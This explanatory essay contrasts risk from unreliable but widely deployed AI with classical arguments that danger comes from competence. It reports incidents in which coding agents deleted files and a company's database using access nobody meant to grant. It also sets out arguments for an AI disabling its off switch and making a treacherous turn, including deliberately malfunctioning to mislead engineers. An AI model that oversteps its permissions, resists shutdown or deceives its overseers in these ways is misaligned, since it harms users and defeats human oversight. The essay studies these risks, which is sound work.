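# Harm from unreliable AI that is widely deployed

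## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI system that often makes mistakes can still do great harm if many people use it and it has access to things that matter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "MAI risk", where the M stands for mediocre, in his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. Much of the literature he was answering dealt with "AGI risk", the danger from superintelligent machines that escape human control (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Marcus did not expect such machines soon. In the near term, he was worried about AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. He measured deployment by how many people use a system and how much of the world it can access.

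In early 2023 language models, the programs behind chatbots, mostly answered questions in a chat window. OpenAI's GPT-4 and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine wrote fluent prose but also stated falsehoods with confidence, a fault known as hallucination. Marcus saw signs that language models were becoming able to do more than chat. OpenAI had reported that a model tricked a person into solving a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. A start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software. In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, a conversation with Ian Bremmer, he dated the main technical advance to 2017 and said the difference now was that everybody was using the tools.

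By late 2026, AI systems had many more users and much more access to outside tools. At least 700 million people used leading systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts. Business Standard's *AI agents* traces the turning point in access to late 2024, when the AI company Anthropic released a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Web browsers that could act for their users followed in 2025, and during 2026 Google and Meta announced assistants that could order food, send emails and book travel, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026*. The models also became far more competent than GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues judge that they generally became more reliable too, though they still commonly err on complex tasks. "Mediocre" therefore fits these systems less well than it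 did in 2023, but people still argue about "unreliable but widely deployed". Marcus has hardened his position, comparing open-ended AI agents to a car with defective brakes in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026).

### Competence and reliability

A system's competence is how hard a task it can do at its best. Its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does the tasks it is capable of, and how limited the damage is when it fails.

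*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions shift, for instance when a user rephrases a request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success, so that people know when to check its work. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how bad the failures are. All four are independent of competence. For example, the paper's formula for consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time gets the lowest score, 0.

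A pocket calculator is limited but reliable. It does only arithmetic, gives the same answer to the same problem every time, shows an error when someone divides by zero, and cannot lose anyone's files.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, met the opposite combination in November 2026. He was using Claude, Anthropic's model, which can write and test software, to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* gives the same account. Renumbering pages is surely not too hard for a system that can repair a codebase, so the episode is weak evidence about Claude's competence. Baude got the files back only because the storage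 service Dropbox had kept older versions where Claude could not reach them.

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on who checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who reads every line of its code before running it, but unacceptable as an unattended system, because every failure would take effect.

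### Agents, access, permission and uplift

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output acts on files, accounts or other systems. In Shivam's example, a chatbot can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and, once the user approves, complete the booking. Agents also differ from ordinary automation, which has long moved money and run machinery without a person at each step. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* explains that automation follows a plan someone fixed in advance, whereas an agent makes its own plan and carries it out. This makes agents more useful for messy tasks, but it also means nobody has read through the steps beforehand.

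Access is the data, money, infrastructure and people that a system can reach and change. Permission is access that someone has granted, knowingly or not. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the customer database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds and a single call to the firm's cloud provider. The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. By the founder's account in The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*, it then found an access token (a digital key) stored elsewhere in the system and used that. The token didn't limit what its holder could do, so PocketOS had in effect unknowingly given the agent permission to destroy its records.

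Bengio and colleagues pair access and permissions with criticality, the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with. They use all three terms to discuss loss of control over far more advanced AI, but the terms apply just as well to ordinary mistakes. Permission to edit a shared calendar and permission to edit a power grid's settings might look alike on a screen, but a mistake in the power grid could do far more harm.

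Uplift is the increase in what a malicious person can achieve with AI over what they could achieve without it. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have returned gives no uplift, even if the text is alarming. Bengio and colleagues cite controlled studies and benchmarks which suggest that AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, but say larger studies need to confirm this. They also report a continuing debate over whether such help mainly makes existing experts more efficient or lets novices do things they could not do before.

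### Three routes to harm

Unreliable AI causes harm most directly when a system with permission to act makes a mistake. Nobody wants the harm, and the system may be working on an ordinary request. The deletions at PocketOS and on Baude's computer are examples. The wrong answer causes damage because it is an action, and a person may have no chance to stop it.

Imperfect help to malicious people is a different case, because they intend the harm. In 2023, Marcus worried about what criminals would do with language models, and he quoted a report from Europol, the European police agency, on faster and more convincing online fraud. According to Business Standard, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had misused its coding agent to automate parts of a cyberattack. The AI's errors partly protect the victims, since a clumsy message or a broken program wastes the attacker's effort. But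 an attacker who can discard bad output and try again may not need a reliable system.

Errors in automated work can also cascade, meaning that one error causes further errors in the systems or people that rely on it. Futurism's *Companies That Adopted AI Agents Alarmed* relays an example from Sayali Patil, a network engineer. An agent assigned to fix slow connections restarts a server while three other services are handling a rush of traffic. The restart would be a reasonable repair on its own, but it disrupts all three services and leaves things worse than before. In a literature review that Bengio and colleagues describe, a lead agent divides the work among several others, and one agent's mistake can pass into the combined result.

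Correlated errors are the same mistake made in many places at once because those places use the same or similar models. One error doesn't have to cause another, so companies that have never dealt with each other can all go wrong at the same time. Bengio and colleagues think correlated errors are plausible where agents share a base model, but they found little evidence of them so far in deployed systems.

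A single incident can combine these routes. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user. The attacker intends the harm, but the agent causes it by using permissions the user granted.

### Counting expected harm

For mistakes by systems with permissions, a simple product gives the average loss to expect:

*expected harm per day = consequential actions per day × error rate × share of errors neither caught nor undone × average loss per uncorrected error*

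A consequential action is one that changes something people care about, such as making a payment or deleting a file, unlike writing a draft that somebody will read before using. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any real deployment.

| | Starting case | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions per day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Errors per day | 100 | 500 |
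| Share neither caught nor undone | 10% | 20% |
| Uncorrected errors per day | 10 | 100 |
| Average loss per uncorrected error | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss per day | $10,000 | $100,000 |

In the later case the system makes half as many mistakes per action, but the daily loss is ten times as large. People catch or undo a smaller share of the errors, which cancels the gain from the lower error rate, so the loss grows tenfold along with use. To hold the loss at $10,000 a day under the new conditions, the developers would have had to cut the error rate to 0.05%, a twentieth of where it started.

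The uncorrected share could rise if people stop checking a system that is usually right or move it from assisting to working unattended, but it could also fall. Baude got his files back, so that error caused him little more than some trouble. But if Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is right, an agent with access to a television production's server wiped a finished season and left the show unable to air. Counts of errors alone are therefore a poor guide to harm. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed a report by the news outlet Axios of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm, and reasonably asked about the rest.

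The same arithmetic can also support wide deployment. The loss per action is one dollar in both columns. If each action brings its user more than a dollar of benefit, then ten times the use means ten times the net gain, and the larger total loss is no reason to stop. People make mistakes too, so the harm AI adds is its losses minus those of whoever did the work before. A critic of wide deployment would have to show something more, such as that the losses fall on people who do not share the benefits, or that some losses are far larger than the average.

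### Why the average can mislead

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers who specialised in risk analysis, objected to using an average in this way in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They called it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same whenever the products match. They proposed listing what can happen, how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. The list can then be used to draw a curve that gives the probability of a loss for each level of severity. The average is a single number taken from that curve and doesn't show its shape.

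In the starting case above, suppose that of every 100,000 uncorrected errors, 99,999 cost $100 each and one costs $90 million. The average is still almost exactly $1,000. With ten uncorrected errors a day, the $90 million loss would occur on average about once every 27 years, so a company that watched its system for a full year would have roughly a 96% chance of not seeing it. In that case it would record losses of $1,000 a day, a tenth of the true expectation, and its managers might reasonably conclude that the system was safe enough to expand. At the later case's hundred uncorrected errors a day, the average wait for the $90 million loss would be under three years.

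Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying probability by severity, and they credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, which is a little odd given what those two wrote about it. But Rabanser and colleagues leave the score out of their overall reliability figure for much the same reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could look quite good if they averaged its safety with everything else.

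Correlated errors can produce the same pattern out of small losses. If the uncorrected errors, which average ten a day and cost $1,000 each, all come from one shared fault, there could be none for 99 days and then a thousand on the hundredth. The average loss would still be $10,000 a day, but a company that could pay that every day out of its revenue might not survive losing $1 million in one day.

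## The view that danger comes from competence

The best-known case for worrying about AI is almost the reverse of Marcus's. It holds that an AI system becomes dangerous by being very good at reaching its goals, and that its mistakes matter less because people can find and fix them. Roughly, the argument is that a capable system may have a goal that people would not approve of, and that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and hard to reach once the system is switched off. So a capable system has reason to gather resources and to stay switched on, and if it is capable enough, people will not be able to stop it.

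In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking said, while answering questions from the public, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He explained that people who build a hydroelectric plant may have nothing against ants, but they will still flood an anthill that is in the way. Max Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

Hawking was replying to a teacher of AI who had suggested something close to Marcus's position. The teacher thought that the media exaggerated the dangers of AI, and that the real danger was that AI, like any complex, half-understood code, could behave unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking agreed about the media, then contrasted competence with malice without addressing the unusual cases. His phrase "the real risk" suggests that he thought them less important, but he didn't explain why.

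### From a goal to a contest

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) added the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent system's only final goal might be to calculate digits of pi. The thesis counters the objection that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind.

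The thesis is only about what is possible, and people who accept the argument disagree about how likely a bad goal is. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had seen no evidence that aligning a machine's goals with human values is extremely hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more pessimistic. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the problem "a very difficult challenge".

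Bostrom calls the next part of the argument instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a goal as limited as making 32 paperclips might not keep a system from pursuing these aims. After making the paperclips, a system with no other goal could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count.

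Stuart Russell's example of self-preservation in *Human Compatible* (2019) is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it's dead. Omohundro uses a chess-playing robot. A short calculation, with invented numbers, shows why such a robot would need no survival instinct. Decision theorists usually model a goal-directed system as choosing the action with the highest expected utility:

*expected utility of an action = sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × value of the outcome)*

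Suppose the robot's goal is to play as many games as it can, and it could play 100 in the coming year. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts, so it can expect to play 90. If it uses the time of one game to disable the switch, and is certain to succeed, it can expect to play 99. Disabling the switch therefore serves the robot's goal, even though the switch is not part of that goal.

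By contrast, a less competent robot whose attempt would work only one time in twenty can expect about 89.6 games from trying, so it does better to leave the switch alone. This assumes nobody reacts to a failed attempt. If people would always switch off a robot that tried and failed, trying would be the better choice only if it worked at least about 91% of the time.

Competence also affects whether a system notices such opportunities. Staying switched on is useful to a stupid chess robot as well as a clever one, but Bostrom thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise this. He adds that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, or that compete with others of similar power. So his version of the argument supports much weaker predictions about systems with limited abilities.

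Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, rejects the chess example. A chess program searches through possible moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power would let it search further, but "stop the engineer" would never be among the moves. This seems right about chess programs. The argument that competence leads to danger requires a system whose model of the world includes itself and the people who might interfere with it. An agent that can run commands on a company's servers is closer to that than a chess program is, though it could be able to take an action without planning to use it to protect itself.

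The claim that people could not stop such a system depends almost entirely on the system's competence. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that an intelligent system would treat barriers as "problems to solve". If engineers stopped it from rewriting its own code, for instance, it might build other agents to do the forbidden work. Bostrom sometimes compares humans with gorillas, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Both are primates, but humans dominate the planet and gorillas are close to dying out. The comparison shows that a gap in intelligence can decide who has power, but it's a single case, and gorillas could not design humans or test early versions of them, as people can with AI.

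Yudkowsky and Soares call their chapter on such a contest "We'd Lose". They see loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. A review in Lawfare called this unproven and listed three questions the book had not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

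The argument also allows that the danger can be prevented. Omohundro defined his "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want, so that a machine can treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is doing something wrong.

### Why mistakes might be self-limiting

If the danger comes from systems that can overcome human resistance, unreliable systems look far less threatening. They often fail visibly, they don't work against the engineers who repair them, and they leave survivors who can learn from what happened. A clumsy chess robot has no reason to resist being switched off, and would probably fail if it tried.

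Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), puts most weight on whether people survive a failure and can try again. An engineer whose first toaster has a flaw can build another, but when France's defences against Germany failed in 1940, the country fell before it could apply the lesson. A commenter on the post applied this distinction to AI, arguing that people get only one chance with misalignment that produces a system scheming to seize power, but that a failure such as "flailing misgeneralisation", in which a system blunders when it meets something new, does not threaten humanity's existence.

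Total losses from an unreliable AI system are limited only if engineers remove faults faster than use of the system grows. Suppose errors cost $1 million this year, and each year engineers remove half of the remaining faults. If use stays constant, losses in later years will be $500,000, $250,000 and so on, and the total will never exceed $2 million. In general, if each year's loss is *r* times the previous year's and *r* is below 1, the total can't exceed the first year's loss divided by (1 − *r*). But if use doubles every year while engineers halve the faults, *r* is exactly 1, and losses continue at $1 million a year for as long as the system runs. If a competent adversary wins, the first loss could be total, and nobody would be able to make repairs.

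People may be unable to correct an unreliable system even when it does nothing to resist them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's records took only nine seconds, so nobody had time to intervene. An error can also destroy the means of fixing errors. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years when NASA sent it a software update in November 1982. The update was meant to help maintain the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA permanently lost contact with the lander and could not send another update to fix the mistake.

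NASA survived the loss of Viking 1 and could build other probes, so the example doesn't refute the claim that survivors learn. It does show that a mistake can be impossible to undo even when no intelligent opponent is involved. The size of the loss depends on what the failing system controlled. Whether errors alone could cause a catastrophe is a separate, harder question.

### The treacherous turn

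Bostrom expected unreliable AI to cause serious harm, and he included that harm in his account of how things might go wrong later. A passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a future in which AI runs trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. This mostly goes well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI. Some people call for tighter regulation, while others want smarter systems with more common sense.

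Bostrom describes a scenario in which AI systems have fewer accidents as they get smarter. Self-driving cars crash less, and military robots hit the wrong targets less often. People conclude from this that "The smarter the AI, the safer it is." Researchers then test a far more general AI in a closed environment, and it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. The people who still warn of danger have been wrong before, and large industries have a stake in going ahead. The researchers release the system, and it turns on them once it is strong enough. Bostrom concludes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and he calls the AI's change in behavior the treacherous turn.

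The chess robot example shows the same pattern. If people always switch off a robot that tries to disable its switch and fails, the robot leaves the switch alone when its chance of success is 50%, 80% or even 90%, but makes the attempt at 92%. Observers who tracked its behaviour as it became more skilled would have seen no attempts until then.

An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned from the start to deceive anyone. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only as intended, by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. He also suggests that an AI might malfunction on purpose, in a way that reassures the engineers who study the failure, so that they put more trust in a successor with similar goals. If so,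 an apparent blunder isn't always proof of incompetence, which makes it harder to interpret the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

The accidents in Bostrom's story do real damage, but they matter most because people draw a false lesson from them. That lesson depends on the empirical assumption that accidents become rarer as systems become smarter. Bostrom also uses "smarter" to cover both competence and reliability. A pocket calculator is very reliable but can't plan strategy, so someone who demands fewer errors from AI need not be asking for superhuman competence. The people in the story who respond to the accidents by calling for tighter oversight might have been right.

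The perfect record also requires the system to judge its own chances well. A robot that believes it has a 95% chance of disabling its switch, when the true figure is 30%, will probably try too early and fail visibly. Sam Marks, whose response to an earlier argument of Yudkowsky's appears in the comments on the 2026 post, made the related point that AI systems may start to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give researchers some chances to learn. These failed attempts would be useful warnings if people recognised them as warnings.

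### Necessary or sufficient?

If the classical argument is sound, three conditions are together sufficient for the worst kind of danger: superhuman competence, a goal that conflicts with human interests, and no effective safeguard. Competence isn't enough by itself. Hawking said people would be in trouble *if* a superintelligent AI's goals weren't aligned with theirs.

Even if high competence is enough to make a system dangerous, none of this shows that a less competent system is safe. A system needs competence to defeat people who are trying to stop it, but the agent at PocketOS met no resistance and needed very little competence to cause its damage. Omohundro himself extends his drives to bacteria, some of which kill people even though they copy themselves and consume resources without any planning.

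People who hold the classical view can accept all this and still have a good reply. An unreliable system can damage only what somebody has let it reach, knowingly or not, so people set the limit on the harm and can lower it after an accident. On this reply, competence matters because it removes that limit, since a sufficiently competent system can get access that nobody gave it and stop people from taking that access away.

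Yudkowsky adds that accidents with weak systems may not teach people enough about strong ones, because any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments with AI that could not. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Someone who repays the ten dollars may still steal the billion if they are intelligent enough to know which sum is worth stealing.

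Other AI safety researchers are more hopeful about learning from weaker systems. The comments on Yudkowsky's post quote Paul Christiano, who expects to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error, and Joe Carlsmith, who points out that people can still learn from failures that are not existential. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that such learning has value. As several commenters concluded, the disagreement is over whether there will be enough of it, and the historical analogies can't settle that. A commenter on another post, *The Problem*, guessed that three years of working with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. If this one person's estimate is even roughly right, a period of flawed AI could greatly reduce the danger from competent AI.

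The reply about access works best at the extremes, such as a calculator that can't reach anything or a superintelligence that might reach everything. The PocketOS agent falls in between. It was competent enough to find and use a key that nobody had meant to give it, but not reliable enough to stop before doing damage. Danger could therefore increase with competence long before any system is superhuman, as agents get better at finding unintended access while still making serious mistakes with it.

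## The view that access makes unreliable systems dangerous

In the classical argument, a highly competent system takes access that nobody wanted it to have. Marcus worries about access that people hand over themselves, to systems that often get things wrong. He didn't number his premises in 2023, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. How much harm someone or something can do depends more on power than on intelligence, and power often comes down to access.
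2. Language models are unreliable, and nobody has much control over what they do.
3. Companies are giving these models to huge numbers of people, some of them criminals, and are connecting them to other software and to human workers.
4. Therefore language models can cause serious harm now, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligent machine.

Marcus supports the first premise with the extreme case of a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who could, in principle, destroy the world. Someone with enough access needs hardly any intelligence to do enormous damage. Intelligence still matters, because getting hold of anything as well guarded as nuclear codes usually takes some, and Marcus calls the idiot's access "ill-deserved". So the argument also needs the third premise, that companies are giving language models access before anyone knows whether they should have it.

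In an interview that Taipei Times ran in June 2023, Marcus said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete enough. He had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause in AI development, but he didn't sign a later statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He still thought things could get very bad, for instance if people used AI to disrupt markets and the victims blamed the wrong country.

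Marcus also called current models a "dress rehearsal" for future systems that might be even harder to control. If people can't control a mediocre system, that is evidence that they would struggle to control a competent one. This puts him closer to the classical argument than his emphasis on mediocrity suggests.

### Earlier versions

The argument predates ChatGPT. In 2015 Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, dismissed the fear that machines would get too smart and take over the world. In UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of artificial intelligence* (2015), he said the problem was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". His book *The Master Algorithm*, published the same year, discussed algorithms that already found people jobs and dates and managed their investments. But the book is about the race to invent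 a far more powerful learning algorithm, so he was not calling for slower development, and making machines smarter is an obvious remedy if the problem is that they are stupid.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, suggested in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that people who see a program beat every human at the board game Go assume it must be clever in other ways, as a human champion would be. This leads them, he thought, to rely on such systems outside the narrow area where they work. A medical program, for example, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was never built to diagnose. Bundy wanted designers to build systems that detect when a task is beyond their limits and warn their users. He thought "dumb" machines could harm individuals through their mistakes but did not threaten humanity, unless people were foolish enough to let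 one launch weapons of mass destruction by itself.

His picture of AI as brilliant in one area and useless everywhere else doesn't fit today's language models very well. But the mistake he described is probably easier to make with them, because a chatbot can talk fluently about almost anything.

AI researchers can be overconfident too. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) blamed four common fallacies for the field's habit of promising too much. She noted that self-driving cars and housekeeping robots had proved much harder to build than many people expected, and that humanlike common sense was still an open problem. Her paper is about failed predictions rather than harm, but people who believe overconfident predictions are more likely to give a brittle system too much autonomy.

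*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that lawmakers and scholars, including critics of AI, tend to assume that deployed systems work, and go straight to debating whether they are fair or explainable. From a database of more than 800 cases, the paper identifies 283 in which the technology's failure led to the reported harm. Some systems attempted tasks that no system could do, such as detecting criminality from a person's face. Others were badly engineered, failed in conditions their designers hadn't planned for, or could not do what the seller claimed. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%.

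The cases came from a list that journalists had helped to compile, so they show how AI fails but not how often. Raji and colleagues add that if a product doesn't work, nobody needs to weigh its harms against its benefits, because it shouldn't be on the market. This seems right for a face scanner that is always wrong, but it doesn't settle what to do about an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

### Whether it replaces the classical argument

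These authors disagree about what the argument implies for worries about superintelligence. Bundy wanted the argument to replace those worries, which he thought distracted people from a real and present threat. Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control to a very intelligent system "extremely premature". They point out that AI has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well. That was reasonable for many of the products they list, but it applies less to models that can write and test software.

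Marcus says that it's "not an either/or situation". When a Google researcher asked him to rank AI against other dangers, he replied that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but nobody concludes that doctors should stop working on sepsis. The analogy is a bit too simple, because people with limited time and money do have to choose what to work on. But he is right that the two arguments are compatible, since the premises about access don't imply that superintelligence is impossible or far away. Bundy's case for ignoring superintelligence rests on separate claims, mainly that intelligence has many dimensions and that earlier waves of AI hype ended in disappointment.

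### Michigan's MiDAS system

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan gave a very simple program a lot of power over people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency was in financial trouble after the 2008 crisis. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which would look for fraud, decide cases and collect the money.

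The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from a lawsuit by former claimants, gives the clearest account of how this worked. One contractor had recommended automation partly because the agency's staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, which they saw as too harsh. MiDAS went live on 1 October 2013. It compared the benefits people had received with the wages their employers had reported for the same three months. If an employer didn't say which weeks the wages were for, the program spread them evenly over all 13 weeks.

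Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would have recorded her as earning $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have worked throughout her claim.

The program then sent a questionnaire asking whether people had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. It made a finding of intentional fraud against anyone who answered the second question with "I needed the money", even if they had answered no to the first. It did the same to anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people never saw the questions. MiDAS went back over six years of claims, so it posted questionnaires to the online accounts of people who had long since stopped claiming. The emails telling people to check their accounts didn't mention fraud. When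 letters came back as undeliverable, the program kept sending mail to the same addresses.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to determine it. People accused of fraud had to repay the supposed overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, with interest of 1% a month. Someone who supposedly owed $1,000 could have to pay $5,000 before interest. People had 30 days to appeal, and many didn't hear about the finding until that time had passed. The agency then took their tax refunds and, if that wasn't enough, part of their wages.

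Appealing on time didn't always stop the agency from taking people's money. In December 2014, it notified Grant Bauserman in two notices that it had found he owed $19,910, according to the Supreme Court of Michigan's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He protested within the deadline, but the hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. At the end of September 2015, the agency finally reviewed what he had submitted. It decided that he had been eligible, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned his money.

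The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and later reviewed the ones it had made. The table uses the final count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last column and the totals are calculated.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals (approximate) |
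|---|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. All these cases together involved 49,910 people, some with more than one case. The agency didn't say how many people had a finding reversed, but the number must be at least 26,000, even if every upheld or appealed case belonged to a different person.

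The full review's figure of 85% is a better estimate of how often MiDAS was wrong when it made findings alone than the commonly quoted 93%. The 93% comes from an early review of only some of the cases, which was reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Dale (2023), the agency's director, was still using it seven years later.

A reversal didn't always mean the person had been owed the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. In other cases, there had been no overpayment. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim count that covered only cases with some staff involvement, attributed 72% of the reversals to the averaging of wages.

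Many of the people affected could not afford to wait for a correction. Carr describes claimants who lost homes and cars, went bankrupt, and were still failing credit checks years later. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled 4–3 that they could sue the state for damages. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled the next year that the agency's supervisors were not liable, because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. In January 2024 a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each.

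MiDAS did so much damage because the agency let its output count as a legal finding and trigger the seizure of money. If it had only produced a list of suspicious claims for staff to look into, it would have been a nuisance. The agency also applied the same few rules to everyone, so a single bad assumption about wages produced thousands of identical errors. The appeals process should have caught those errors, but it depended on notices that people often didn't receive, and it put the burden of proof on the people the program had flagged.

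The agency also had little financial reason to look for mistakes, because claimants bore the losses and the state collected the money. Michigan Public reported that the state fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

Adding a person to the process wasn't enough to fix it. Staff who decided cases followed the same decision rules as the program, and the agency later reversed 44% of the findings that involved an investigator. That is about half the reversal rate for the program alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem in Idaho, where officials who heard appeals against a benefits algorithm said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

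MiDAS strongly supports the first premise of Marcus's argument, because it did enormous harm with almost no intelligence. But it is weak evidence of how a language model with similar powers would behave, because it was a set of if-then rules and was perfectly consistent even in its mistakes.

### Mediocre machines and incompetent people

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* is written for readers who ignore warnings about AI because they don't expect artificial general intelligence soon. It argues that a system can be dangerous if it is skilled in just one area, such as biology or hacking, and compares such a system to a toddler with a gun. Because AI progress has been uneven, the article says, the first risks to society as a whole will probably come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

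This is quite different from Marcus's position. A system that could help an expert design a new bioweapon would be dangerous because it was very competent at that task, and its mediocrity at everything else would hardly matter. Transformer also accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on general intelligence, and says that people should keep worrying about them.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, considers whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe in a civilisation that responds badly to new technology. In its scenarios, the incompetence lies with the people in charge of the AI rather than with the AI itself. The AI systems are slightly better than humans in the relevant fields, and a competent society would catch them. According to the post, most well-known stories about AI takeover are instead about whether a very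 intelligent AI could beat a reasonably competent civilisation.

In the post's scenarios, the danger is often obvious. A government minister tells an AI company to turn off its safety filters because they are hurting the country's competitiveness. Companies refuse to use a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%. Some people openly help an AI with bad goals because they find it exciting or profitable. When the first people die, officials play down the deaths.

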